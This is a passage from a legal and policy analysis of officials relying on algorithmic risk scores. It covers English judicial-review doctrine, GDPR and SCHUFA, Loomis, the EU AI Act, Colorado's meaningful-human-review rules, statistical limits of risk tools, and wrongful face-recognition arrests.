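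A public authority unlawfully fetters its discretion when it applies a rule or policy without considering exceptions. In *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector*, Oswald (2018) argues that such long-standing rules, which courts made for human decisions, can also guide the use of algorithms. In *Administrative Law and the Machines of Government*, Jennifer Cobbe (2019) applied judicial review to automated decisions. In judicial review, a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, usually without asking whether it made the best decision. Citing Cobbe, Sales suggests that courts may find automated systems inappropriate where officials are likely to need case-by-case discretion or a policy is likely to need exceptions. Citing Oswald, he says that an official must not refuse to consider a relevant factor merely because the algorithm was not trained on it.

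An official can follow the score every time without breaking this rule, but not if they would follow it whatever the person said. McCann's shelter employee could check and follow a thousand suggestions without fettering their discretion. These English rules do not govern an American bail judge, whose mistakes a higher court would correct on appeal, but we can imagine an English official with the same power. If that official refuses to consider the discharge papers and says "I go by the score," the decision is unlawful even if jail was the right result, whereas ordering jail after reading and considering the papers would not fetter the official's discretion.

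Courts have applied the rule with varying strictness. Williams describes a range from cases that allow a policy only a small role to some that let officials apply one almost automatically. She puts *EK (Ivory Coast)*, a 2014 immigration case, at the permissive end. The Court of Appeal, with Lord Sales in the majority, upheld the refusal of a student's application after her college had withdrawn her sponsorship by mistake. Williams fears that automated systems will push officials towards this end, where speed and efficiency come first even if some individuals suffer injustice.

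### Facts that count and facts that do not

A second rule requires officials to consider everything that the statute makes relevant, expressly or by implication, and to ignore what is irrelevant. In the *Venables* case, the Home Secretary broke this rule by letting public demands and newspaper campaigns influence his decision on how long two children convicted of murder should serve. Officials can normally decide how much weight to give a relevant fact.

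Sales explains that an official using a tool could break the rule in two ways. An official who follows the tool's prompt and ignores other important facts has failed to consider something relevant. The official who ignores the discharge papers makes this mistake and also fetters their discretion. An official who uses an output for a decision it was not meant to support may have relied on something irrelevant. Jailing the seventeen-year-old on a score designed for adults would be open to this second objection, even if the official had thought hard about the score.

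The inputs may also be irrelevant. Williams gives the example of a marketing company that found HP Sauce to be the favourite brand of people who voted for Brexit. It would be absurd for a public decision to depend on how someone had voted, but if it properly could, a tool might improve its predictions by using data on sauce purchases. Most people, however, expect a relevant fact to have some causal connection with the outcome. Williams thinks the law needs a more sophisticated account of relevance to deal with such correlations.

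Drawing on Oswald, Sales lists four things that courts should check an official has considered:

- whether the inputs have a justifiable connection to the decision
- how accurately the tool performs in actual use
- how much the facts outside the algorithm matter
- how uncertain the causal link is between the inputs and the prediction

An official with ten minutes for a bail hearing could perhaps manage the third. The agency would have to investigate the others in advance and tell its staff what it found.

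### Who is making the decision?

The rule against unauthorised delegation applies where a statute gives a decision to a particular person or body. Because ministers cannot decide everything personally, English courts have accepted since the *Carltona* case of 1943 that officials may act in a minister's name. Sales warns against assuming that this principle extends to software, or that a power to delegate to another person includes a power to delegate to a machine.

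Officials may lawfully take advice but may not let someone else make their decision for them, so delegation may not be a significant issue when an official actively decides with a tool's help. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), a minister had a policy of refusing permission to dig for minerals on certain farmland unless the agriculture minister withdrew his objection. The court quashed a refusal made under this policy because the minister had in effect handed the decision to his colleague. An official whose policy is to release everyone unless the tool recommends against it has done much the same with an algorithm. According to Sales, using a tool could be lawful if officials can show that they exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the decision, and considered all the relevant data.

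Administrative law also partly supports the noise objection. Sales notes that courts increasingly value consistent policies, and that people sometimes have a right to a decision under the policy a public body has adopted. Before departing from a policy that favours someone, the body may have to let that person respond. If a published policy says that people with low scores should be released, an official who jails one of them on a hunch could face a legal challenge. These protections are most useful against an upward override, while the rule against fettering is most useful to someone asking for a downward one.

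McCann goes further than Sales and denies that an algorithm can exercise discretion. An algorithm may be unpredictable, and may even give different answers for the same inputs, but McCann does not count randomness as discretion. Its designers have set the limits of that variation in advance, and its criteria do not change when an unusual case arrives. Using an algorithm therefore spreads discretion among the managers who choose it, its designers, the staff who shape its input data, and the official who receives the output. In the bail case, each could assume that somebody else will deal with the hospital stays. McCann worries that nobody then feels committed to the result, because the designers never see the defendant and the official can blame the score.

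McCann finds a partial remedy in Canadian cases about tribunals whose members meet to discuss pending decisions so that their rulings stay consistent. Courts allow such meetings if attendance is voluntary, nobody takes minutes, the discussion keeps to law and policy, and the members who heard the case make the final decision. McCann argues by analogy that an agency should not make officials use an algorithm unless the legislature has directed it to, and should ask officials whether they feel free to refuse. But if some officials use the tool and others ignore it, much of the noise that the agency hoped to remove will return.

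Moving decisions to designers can also make them easier to challenge. Williams observes that people who automate a decision often have to write down criteria that an official would have applied vaguely or even unconsciously. Courts can examine those criteria, and she expects them to defer less to public bodies as a result. But documenting a rule that excludes hospital stays does not change what it excludes, so written criteria do not replace an official who can make an exception.

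### Whether judicial review can cope

Lord Sales devoted both speeches to whether courts can enforce these duties. He is cautiously optimistic, and his doubts mostly concern procedure. Judicial review relies on written evidence, rarely involves cross-examination, and normally requires a claim within three months. Someone who wants to challenge an opaque tool may need its code, its training manuals and an expert witness before knowing whether they have a case. Sales proposes that courts extend the deadline where necessary, hear more expert evidence, and require public bodies to disclose the relevant facts before proceedings begin. Where there are signs of a systemic fault, he suggests that the public body should have to explain how its system works and what results it produces.

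In 2024, Sales also suggested that if a public body cannot explain how its system works, courts may have to presume the decision unlawful and order a human official to make it again. He left this out of his 2025 speech, which repeats much of the earlier one. But he was firmer in 2025 about using an automated system without oversight from the person who holds the discretion, saying that it "may be unlawful" rather than, as in 2024, that it "may be illegitimate."

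Explaining the code would not show whether an official who always follows the score had considered the discharge papers. The best evidence would be reasons written at the time, but English law imposes no general duty to give them. Sales notes that where a duty exists, courts are wary of reasons that appear only after a challenge. An official whose files all say "agreed with score" would then have some difficulty defending a decision. Where there is no duty, the person in jail may struggle to prove that the official did not consider the papers.

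Another difficulty is that judicial review mainly examines one person's case, while a flawed tool can affect thousands. Sales recommends grouping claims about the same algorithm, but doubts that courts are equipped to judge statistically whether a whole system carries an unacceptable risk of unfairness. Even when a claim succeeds, he expects courts to look for orders that give the public body time to fix an expensive and generally effective system rather than scrap it. He thinks Parliament is better placed to say which decisions officials should not automate, but parliamentary time is short, and courts will have to proceed case by case until Parliament acts.

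## Statutes and court rulings on officials who use algorithms

The English rule against fettering binds officials whether or not they use software. Legislators, regulators and courts in many countries have also made rules specifically for decisions involving algorithms. Green sorted the 41 documents in his 2022 survey by what they require of the human. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 stress that an official keeps discretion, and 7 require human input to be "meaningful."

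These groups differ in legal force. All 20 restrictions on solely automated decisions came from proposed or enacted laws. Of the 14 documents on discretion, one was a law, three were official guidance, and the other ten were manuals, policies and court rulings about American risk assessments. Only two of the seven documents on meaningful input were proposed or enacted laws. In 2022, most of this legislation therefore dealt with solely automated decisions. Officials who were given an algorithm's score had to rely mainly on guidance and manuals, though newer laws address their situation more fully.

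### When a machine decides alone

The best-known restriction is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

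According to Green, Kenya and South Africa prohibit solely automated decisions by default, while Brazil and Uganda allow them but protect the people affected.

Read literally, "solely" in Article 22 excludes nearly every decision in which an official receives a score, because a person signs the final order. Regulators have tried to stop organisations from exploiting this. A working party of EU data protection authorities said, in guidance that Green quotes, that human oversight must be more than "a token gesture." The UK Information Commissioner's Office said in 2020 that a decision stays within Article 22 if a human has merely "rubber-stamped" it. Both told reviewers to weigh the recommendation alongside all other available information.

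In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency for information about the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

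The court was worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The agency would not have to explain its method to the applicant, because it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

The same reasoning could apply to a public office. If a benefits agency buys fraud scores from a contractor and its caseworkers stop payments almost every time a score is high, the contractor's scoring might be the automated decision, even though a caseworker signs every letter. The court did not specify how much reliance is too much, but the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Frequent agreement with the scores does not prove that caseworkers are inattentive, so a court applying the test to them would also need evidence of how they reached their decisions.

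Austria's Supreme Administrative Court considered this question two weeks later. The national employment service had planned to use an algorithm to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work, while its advisers kept the final say over who received which kind of help. The court held that, despite the advisers' formal authority, the estimate could itself be an automated decision if it decisively guided them, and sent the case back for further findings.

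In February 2025 the EU court built on SCHUFA in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that the company could explain how far the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. In the bail example, an explanation of that kind would show that the man's whole score came from the two missed hearings, so his lawyer would know to contest those.

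After the 2020 guidance, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, in force since February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful", but a minister may make regulations specifying which cases qualify.

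The same Act also now lets organisations make most significant decisions automatically, unless the decisions use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. A British agency with overworked caseworkers therefore has less reason to present automated decisions as human ones, since it can often automate openly and offer a review afterwards.

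California's privacy regulator has defined human involvement more precisely, in rules on automated decisions that businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. The human must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. If a business meets all three conditions, its technology falls outside the rules on automated decisions. A clerk who has authority to refuse the recommendation but sees only the score would fail the second condition. The rules cover private businesses, so they do not protect people dealing with a court or a welfare office.

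California's SB 947 concerns automated decisions that public and private employers make about their workers. It covers an agency's decision to discipline a caseworker, for example, but not the caseworker's decisions about families.

### Judges who keep their discretion

American courts have mostly considered whether a judge may look at a score at all. In *Malenchik v. State* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consider scores from two questionnaires, one on the risk of reoffending and the other on substance abuse. A judge may not treat a high score as an aggravating circumstance that justifies a longer sentence, but may use it to decide how the offender serves the sentence, for instance whether to suspend part of it or order a treatment programme. Green notes that the court left the weight of the scores to the trial judge's discretion.

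The Wisconsin Supreme Court reached a similar result in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the trial judge mentioned this when ruling out probation. Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process, partly because he could not check its accuracy while Northpointe kept its method secret, and partly because a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence.

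The court upheld the sentence but restricted the use of COMPAS. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community under supervision. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any pre-sentence report that contains a COMPAS score must carry five written warnings:

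- Northpointe has treated its method as a trade secret and has not disclosed how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores.
- The scores come from group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study to validate it for Wisconsin's population.
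- COMPAS was not developed for sentencing. It was meant to help the corrections department with decisions about treatment, supervision and parole.

The last warning is remarkable because the court in effect told judges that they were using the tool outside its intended purpose and allowed them to continue. It tells judges that the tool may be a poor fit for their decisions, but not how poor or what to do about it. The second warning is also of little practical help, because a judge who reads that the score cannot identify an individual must still decide what it adds to a decision about one person.

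Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but would also have required sentencing judges to explain on the record the tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses. She wrote that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case. Her proposal would have given appeal courts an explanation to examine. Under the majority's rule, a judge can satisfy the requirement by citing the seriousness of the offence and the offender's record, which are available in almost any case, so it is hard to know whether the score changed the sentence.

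Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in the 2021 wording that Green quotes, requires federal agencies to include specific points for human intervention in decisions likely to have a high or very high impact, and a human must make the final decision. Agencies must also assess the likely impact before they put a system into use. But the quoted wording does not specify what that human must read, so a caseworker who approves every recommendation unread could be said to have made the final decision.

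### Designing a tool so that people can overrule it

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates the tool as well as the decision. It lists as high-risk the use of AI to assess, on behalf of law enforcement authorities, the risk that someone will reoffend, and to decide who is eligible for essential public benefits. Article 14(4) requires companies to supply such systems in a form that gives the people overseeing them five abilities, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

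They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for faults and unexpected results. A benefits officer would need to know, for example, that nobody had tested the system on self-employed claimants. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names and treats as a particular concern when a system makes recommendations. Finally, they must be able to interpret the output correctly. With a scale like the PSA's, they would need to know that a score of 4 out of 6 does not mean a two-in-three chance of missing court.

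The fourth ability is the closest to discretion in the sense used here. In any situation, the person must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The option not to use the system matters in cases such as that of the seventeen-year-old whom the court should never have scored. It lets an official leave the score out of the decision altogether, rather than start from the recommendation and argue against it. Finally, the person must be able to intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely. This makes more sense for a machine that runs continuously, or for software that sorts a thousand claims overnight, than for a single score in a bail file.

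Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable officials to oversee an AI system, but it does not oblige officials to do so. A provider could comply by writing a clear manual and including an override button, even if no official ever used it. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. At least two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, although the law may exempt police and border authorities where this would be disproportionate.

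Article 26 of the Act sets separate duties for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the provider's instructions and, where it controls the input data, ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. It must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and report the problem. When a listed high-risk system makes or assists decisions about people, the deployer must tell them that it is in use.

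"Support" could include the time an official needs to open the file, but Article 26 sets no minimum time or maximum caseload. The requirement of authority is firmer, because a manager who disciplined benefits officers whenever they departed from the score would have trouble claiming that the officers had authority to overrule it.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Until then, officials in the EU must rely on data protection law and national administrative law.

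In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A system can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who operate them, and ensure suitable human oversight. People affected by a decision should, where appropriate, have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal.

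The memorandum leaves agencies to work out what suitable oversight means. It applies only to the executive branch, so it does not govern how federal probation officers, who work for the courts, use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment. It also does not bind state judges who use the PSA.

### Colorado's definition of meaningful human review

Green found in 2022 that none of the documents demanding meaningful oversight defined it precisely. The documents did suggest that a reviewer should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm. Colorado has since turned similar ideas into a statutory definition. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the governor signed the law in May 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

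Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines meaningful human review as review by someone with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained for the task, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of input and the principal factors behind it. The organisation need not reveal source code or other trade secrets for this purpose.

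The phrase "primary evidence" matters because bank statements, or a letter from the person concerned, might show that the database supplying the tool is wrong or incomplete. A reviewer who only compares the number of missed payments in the tool with the number in the database would not find those errors. To help reviewers judge the output, developers must tell organisations that use their tools about the intended uses, known harmful or inappropriate uses, and circumstances in which nobody should use them.

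A person may ask for this review after a decision has gone against them, if the tool "materially influenced" the decision. The decision must also fall in one of seven areas, which include jobs, housing, lending, health care and essential government services. Under the same conditions, the person may ask for inaccurate personal data to be corrected. The organisation must provide meaningful human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable." The right to correction does not cover predictions or scores. A tenant could therefore have a false record of unpaid rent corrected, but would have to ask the reviewer to consider an objection that the prediction itself was wrong.

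The seven areas covered by Colorado's law include essential government services but not bail or sentencing. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Law said in October that the law does not apply to state and local governments, although the department encourages them to comply voluntarily. If that interpretation stands, a county caseworker would have no duty to follow the most detailed definition of human review in American law, but a private company that decides eligibility on an agency's behalf might.

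The rules that will accompany the law are unfinished and may change. The first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), appeared on 11 August. It bases the type of review on why the tool may have failed. If the person's request suggests a technical fault, the reviewer may correct the tool and run the decision again. Rerunning the tool is of little use if it lacked important information, used the wrong factors, or was never meant for this kind of decision, or if the case was unusual. The reviewer should then normally consider whether the person's additional evidence changes the result.

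The draft illustrates this with a tenant whose landlord refuses to renew a lease because a tool predicts that the tenant will not pay. The tool counted violations of the rental agreement but did not know that investigations had found the tenant not at fault for some of them. Running the tool again would produce the same prediction, so the reviewer must read the evidence from the investigations. The hospital stays in the bail example raise the same problem.

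Another of the draft's examples is harder to reconcile with the statute, which requires a reviewer to consider available primary evidence. In the example, a shop's tool refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer finds that the tool worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and can then confirm the refusal without examining the underlying evidence. This is sensible if the customer has offered nothing new, but a tool can work as designed and still give a poor answer for an unusual person. If businesses treated this example as the normal case, many reviews would consist of checking that the software had run.

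The August draft also has provisions to keep the reviewer independent. Whenever feasible, the reviewer should be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. Senior managers may not influence the outcome, and the organisation must protect the reviewer from retaliation. No automated decision-making tool may assist with the review. According to Mondaq, a revised draft of 6 October permits software that only summarises or organises information, and allows outside reviewers if their contracts prevent the organisation from influencing individual decisions.

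The August draft requires the reviewer to give the person reasons that address the evidence, rather than simply recite the tool's general logic. The organisation must keep a record of the reviewer's training, the evidence available, the times of the review and a written justification. The recorded times would show whether a reviewer had confirmed forty refusals in an hour. Lord Sales pointed out that English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, so the draft would give a Colorado tenant a right that many people who challenge an English public body lack. The review could take up to 45 days, during which the organisation must suspend the adverse decision "where possible."

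One provision of the August draft could encourage the wrong behaviour by treating a full reversal as a sign that a review was meaningful. A reversal shows that the reviewer had the power to change the result, but like any override it may be a mistake. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports questions at a public hearing on 26 October about whether the rules should focus on the independence and quality of a review or on whether it changes the outcome.

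Another dispute is over when a tool has materially influenced a decision, since the person has no right to a review otherwise. One standard that the attorney general put out for comment in August would presume influence if the decision-maker had reviewed the output and the decision agreed with it. The organisation could rebut this presumption with evidence that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026). This gives organisations a reason to ask staff for their own view first. The standard is also more practical than the test in SCHUFA, because it specifies what evidence can distinguish agreement with the output from dependence on it.

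Enforcement may be slow to start. Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, so the tenant cannot sue under the law, and an organisation will usually have 60 days to correct a violation before facing an action. A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's earlier AI law, passed in 2024, has further delayed enforcement. On 27 April, the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gave xAI 28 days from the final adoption of rules, including rules for any replacement law, to ask for an injunction. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the state may not investigate or penalise alleged violations that occur before the court rules on that request or within 14 days afterwards.

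If Colorado adopted its rules on 15 December, for example, xAI would have until 12 January to file, and the protected period would last until two weeks after a ruling, which might take months. The attorney general had also said, in a joint court filing quoted by StateScoop (2026), that he did not intend to enforce the old law or a replacement until the rulemaking was over. On 3 November, less than two months before the law takes effect, Legal 500 described the final rules as still to come.

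### How the texts compare

The table sets out what each text requires of the human. "Fit" means whether the tool suits the case.

| Text | Who reviews | What they must consider | May they override? | Must they judge fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* | Sentencing judge | Factors other than the score that independently support the sentence | Yes | No, but they receive a warning about COMPAS's purpose |
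| GDPR, Article 22 | A person acting for the organisation, on request | The affected person's point of view | Implied by the right to contest | No |
| UK Act of 2025 | A person meaningfully involved, or one who intervenes on request | Any representations the affected person makes | Implied by the right to contest | No |
| Canada's directive (2021 wording) | A human who makes the final decision in high-impact cases | Not specified in the quoted wording | Yes | No; the agency assesses impact beforehand |
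| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People with competence, training, authority and support | No set list; they must be able to understand and interpret the output | Yes, or decline to use the system | They must be able to, but have no express duty |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Trained staff with suitable oversight | Left to the agency | Left to the agency | No; the agency tests the system beforehand |
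| California's privacy rules | A person at the business | The output and other relevant information | Yes | No |
| Colorado's statute | A trained person with authority | Relevant, available primary evidence | Yes | They must have information on intended use and limits |
| Colorado's August draft | Where feasible, someone independent of the first decision | The person's request, circumstances and evidence | Yes | Yes, if the request suggests a poor fit |

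The easiest safeguard to write into law is the authority to depart from the tool, and most of the texts grant or imply it. They are less consistent about what the official must read. *Loomis* requires reasons independent of the tool's output but not necessarily new information, while California and Colorado require the human to look beyond the output. None of the texts guarantees the official a minimum time for each case.

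The last column has the largest gaps. Agencies and developers do much of the checking that a tool is suitable, and they do it before any case arises. These checks can rule out a tool that performs badly for everyone, but they cannot identify a defendant for whom an otherwise good tool is wrong. Colorado's draft gives that task to a reviewer, but only after the decision, at the affected person's request, and outside the criminal courts.

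## How to judge whether a tool fits the case

A tool can work as its designers intended and still mislead an official about the case at hand. The designers may have built it for a different decision or group of people, or trained it to predict something other than what the law requires the official to decide. The tool may lack an important fact or use one that is out of date. Conditions may also have changed since anyone tested it.

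### A different decision

Many risk tools, including COMPAS, predict whether police will arrest a person again within two years. The Appeal's *Risk Assessment*, an explainer on tools in American criminal justice, points out that such a score is of little use before trial, when the judge is concerned with a much shorter period. If police arrest 40 percent of a group within two years, at a steady pace, they arrest only about 10 percent in the first six months. A bail judge who used the two-year figure for a trial six months away would overestimate the risk fourfold.

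A tool can also be used to support a decision with much higher stakes. In September 2023, a face recognition system at a casino in Reno alerted security staff that a customer, Jason Killinger, might be a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. If guards use such an alert only to decide whom to approach, a false one leads to a short conversation. But according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, an officer arrested Killinger for trespassing, although he was carrying several identity documents with a different name from the banned man's, including a driving licence with his photograph. The officer later testified that an arrest of this kind required corroboration and that he had none.

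### A different population

A tool's flags can also be right much less often in one place than in another, even if its sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom it leaves unflagged. If both are 70 percent for a tool that predicts missed hearings, it flags 70 percent of the people who will miss a hearing and leaves unflagged 70 percent of those who will attend.

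In a court where 300 of every 1,000 defendants miss a hearing, the tool flags 210 of them. It also wrongly flags 30 percent of the other 700, or 210, so half of the flagged defendants will miss a hearing. In a court where only 100 of every 1,000 miss a hearing, the tool flags 70 of them and wrongly flags 270 of the other 900, so only about one in five flagged defendants will miss a hearing.

| Share of all defendants who miss a hearing | Rightly flagged, per 1,000 | Wrongly flagged, per 1,000 | Flagged people who miss a hearing | Unflagged people who miss a hearing |
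|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 350 | 150 | 70% | 30% |
| 30% | 210 | 210 | 50% | 16% |
| 10% | 70 | 270 | 21% | 5% |

If p is the share of all defendants who miss a hearing, the share of flagged defendants who do so is

sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

Whether a judge should follow a flag can therefore depend on the court. If a wrong release does three times as much harm as a wrong detention, releasing flagged defendants reduces harm only when more than 75 percent of the overridden flags were wrong. In the 30 percent court, half the flags are wrong, so releasing everyone the tool flags would do more harm than jailing them all. In the 10 percent court, 79 percent of the flags are wrong, so releasing them all would do less harm, and the judge could conclude this without knowing anything about the individual defendants.

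Developers often summarise a tool's performance with its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random person with the outcome than to a random person without it, counting ties as half. This tool's AUC is 0.70 in all three courts, so a judge who knows only the AUC cannot tell whether a flag is right half the time or a fifth of the time.

American federal courts use the Pretrial Risk Assessment, which sorts defendants into five levels of risk. According to The Appeal, fewer than 20 percent of the people at the highest level face a new charge while on release, though a judge might assume that this level means a chance of 80 to 100 percent.

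Sensitivity and specificity may differ between groups. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) note in *Ground(less) Truth* that models predicting re-arrest are less reliable for groups that courts often denied bail in the past. Developers have little data on whether released members of these groups are re-arrested, because so many were kept in jail.

### A different outcome

The Appeal reports that courts sometimes judge the risk of a new offence with tools developed to predict whether defendants will return to court. In the bail example, the PSA would give the man 4 out of 6 for failure to appear but only 2 for a new arrest. A judge who took the 4 as a measure of danger would be treating two stays in hospital as evidence that he might hurt somebody. A missed hearing is weak evidence of flight too. According to The Appeal, most people who miss court are not trying to evade it, and some are homeless,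 have no childcare or have forgotten the hearing.

Guerdan and colleagues write Y* for the outcome an official cares about and Y for the proxy label, the recorded outcome that a tool predicts in its place. A judge may care about new crimes, but no database lists them all, so developers use new arrests. The Appeal objects that arrests depend at least as much on policing as on what people do. Police make no arrest for many crimes, and they arrest some people who have committed none.

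Suppose 30 percent of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit a new crime. Police catch two-thirds of the offenders in one neighbourhood and one-third in the other, so the re-arrest rates are 20 and 10 percent. A tool that predicts arrests perfectly will rate defendants in the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, though they reoffend no more often. Testing the tool on more arrest records would not reveal the problem, because those records have the same distortion. Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the tool's predictions with several other outcomes that experts consider relevant. Agreement among them would be some evidence that re-arrest is a sound proxy for reoffending, unless they all depended on the same police patrols.

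The Allegheny Family Screening Tool predicts whether a court will remove a child from home, while the worker taking the call must decide whether the county should investigate. Guerdan and colleagues point out that some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, appear in the records only for families the county chose to investigate. If past interventions prevented harm in the most dangerous homes, those homes look safe in the records, and a tool trained on them may underestimate the risk to the children who would benefit most from help.

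They also describe a thought experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues called the Oracle Test. An official imagines that the tool predicts its outcome perfectly and asks what concerns would remain. Even if the tool correctly predicted that the man would miss a hearing, the bail judge would still want to know whether the man would be abroad or in the hospital, and whether a phone call from his sister could prevent the absence.

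### Old facts and changed conditions

A tool may lack some inputs, such as the hospital stays, and the inputs it does have may be out of date. For example, a database may still list a charge that the prosecutor dropped last week. An official with the court file can often spot this kind of error.

Changed conditions are harder to notice because every input may be correct. Suppose a court starts sending text reminders, and the share of defendants who miss a hearing falls from 30 to 10 percent. If the tool's sensitivity and specificity stay at 70 percent, its flags will go from being right half the time to about a fifth of the time, but judges will see the same scores on the same forms as before.

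Face recognition provides real examples of outdated inputs and changed conditions. It is also the best-documented case of officials using an output for more than its stated purpose.

### From investigative lead to identification

To search for a suspect, a police examiner uploads a picture of the suspect's face, known as the probe image. Facial recognition software turns the picture into a numerical code, compares it with the codes of photographs in a database, and typically lists the closest matches. Everyone on the list looks somewhat like the suspect, but the suspect may not be on it. Police departments therefore describe a match as an investigative lead, meaning a reason to look for evidence about that person.

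This caution is necessary because the database is so large. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. A search of 20 million photographs would then return about 20 false matches and at most one correct match.

In October 2018, a man stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The police ran a dark image from the shop's security camera, in which a hat partly hid the thief's face, through face recognition software. The software returned Robert Williams's expired driving licence. The *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union and elsewhere filed for him, sets out what he alleges happened next.

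The examiner's report stated in capitals that the match was not a positive identification. Detective Donald Bussa put Williams's current licence photograph among five others and showed them to a security consultant, who picked Williams. She had not been in the shop and had only watched the same poor footage, and police had already told her about the match. Bussa then asked for an arrest warrant, describing the search result as a "hit" without mentioning the quality of the image or that the consultant was not an eyewitness. He also did not mention that the software had matched the expired licence but not the newer one, which was a reason to doubt the result.

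A supervisor who worked in timekeeping approved the request, a prosecutor authorised it, and a magistrate issued the warrant. Neither the prosecutor nor the magistrate received the video. In January 2020, officers arrested Williams in front of his wife and two young daughters, and he spent about 30 hours in jail. He had been driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft. Two investigators realised they had the wrong man when Williams held the picture next to his own face. Bussa could have made nearly the same comparison at his desk with the licence photograph he already had.

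Detroit banned face recognition in non-violent theft cases from September 2019, before the arrest, but the warrant for Williams was already a month old. According to Metro Times, police arrested two other Detroiters after faulty matches even under new policies. The city settled with Williams in June 2024 without admitting liability. It agreed to pay him $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*.

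Under the settlement attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), police may not arrest anyone based only on a match, or only on a match and a lineup. They need additional independent evidence. They may use the software only for serious violent crimes and the most serious kind of home invasion, and two examiners and a supervisor must approve each lead. The court can enforce the agreement for four years.

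Facial recognition software picks a person because he resembles the suspect, so a witness who then picks him out of a lineup may only be confirming the resemblance. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls this "a rigged lineup." Detroit's police now need independent and reliable evidence against a person before they may hold a lineup.

Police elsewhere have kept making the same mistakes. In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car that turned out to be stolen, and face recognition software gave Jalil Richardson as an 85 percent match for the seller. Richardson lived 400 miles away, and time cards showed that he had been at work. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) reports that he spent 86 days in custody before prosecutors dropped the charges. The sheriff's office denied that face recognition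 had been the deciding factor, but the only other investigative step Reason could identify was a photo lineup. The 85 percent measures how alike two pictures are, not the chance that Richardson was guilty.

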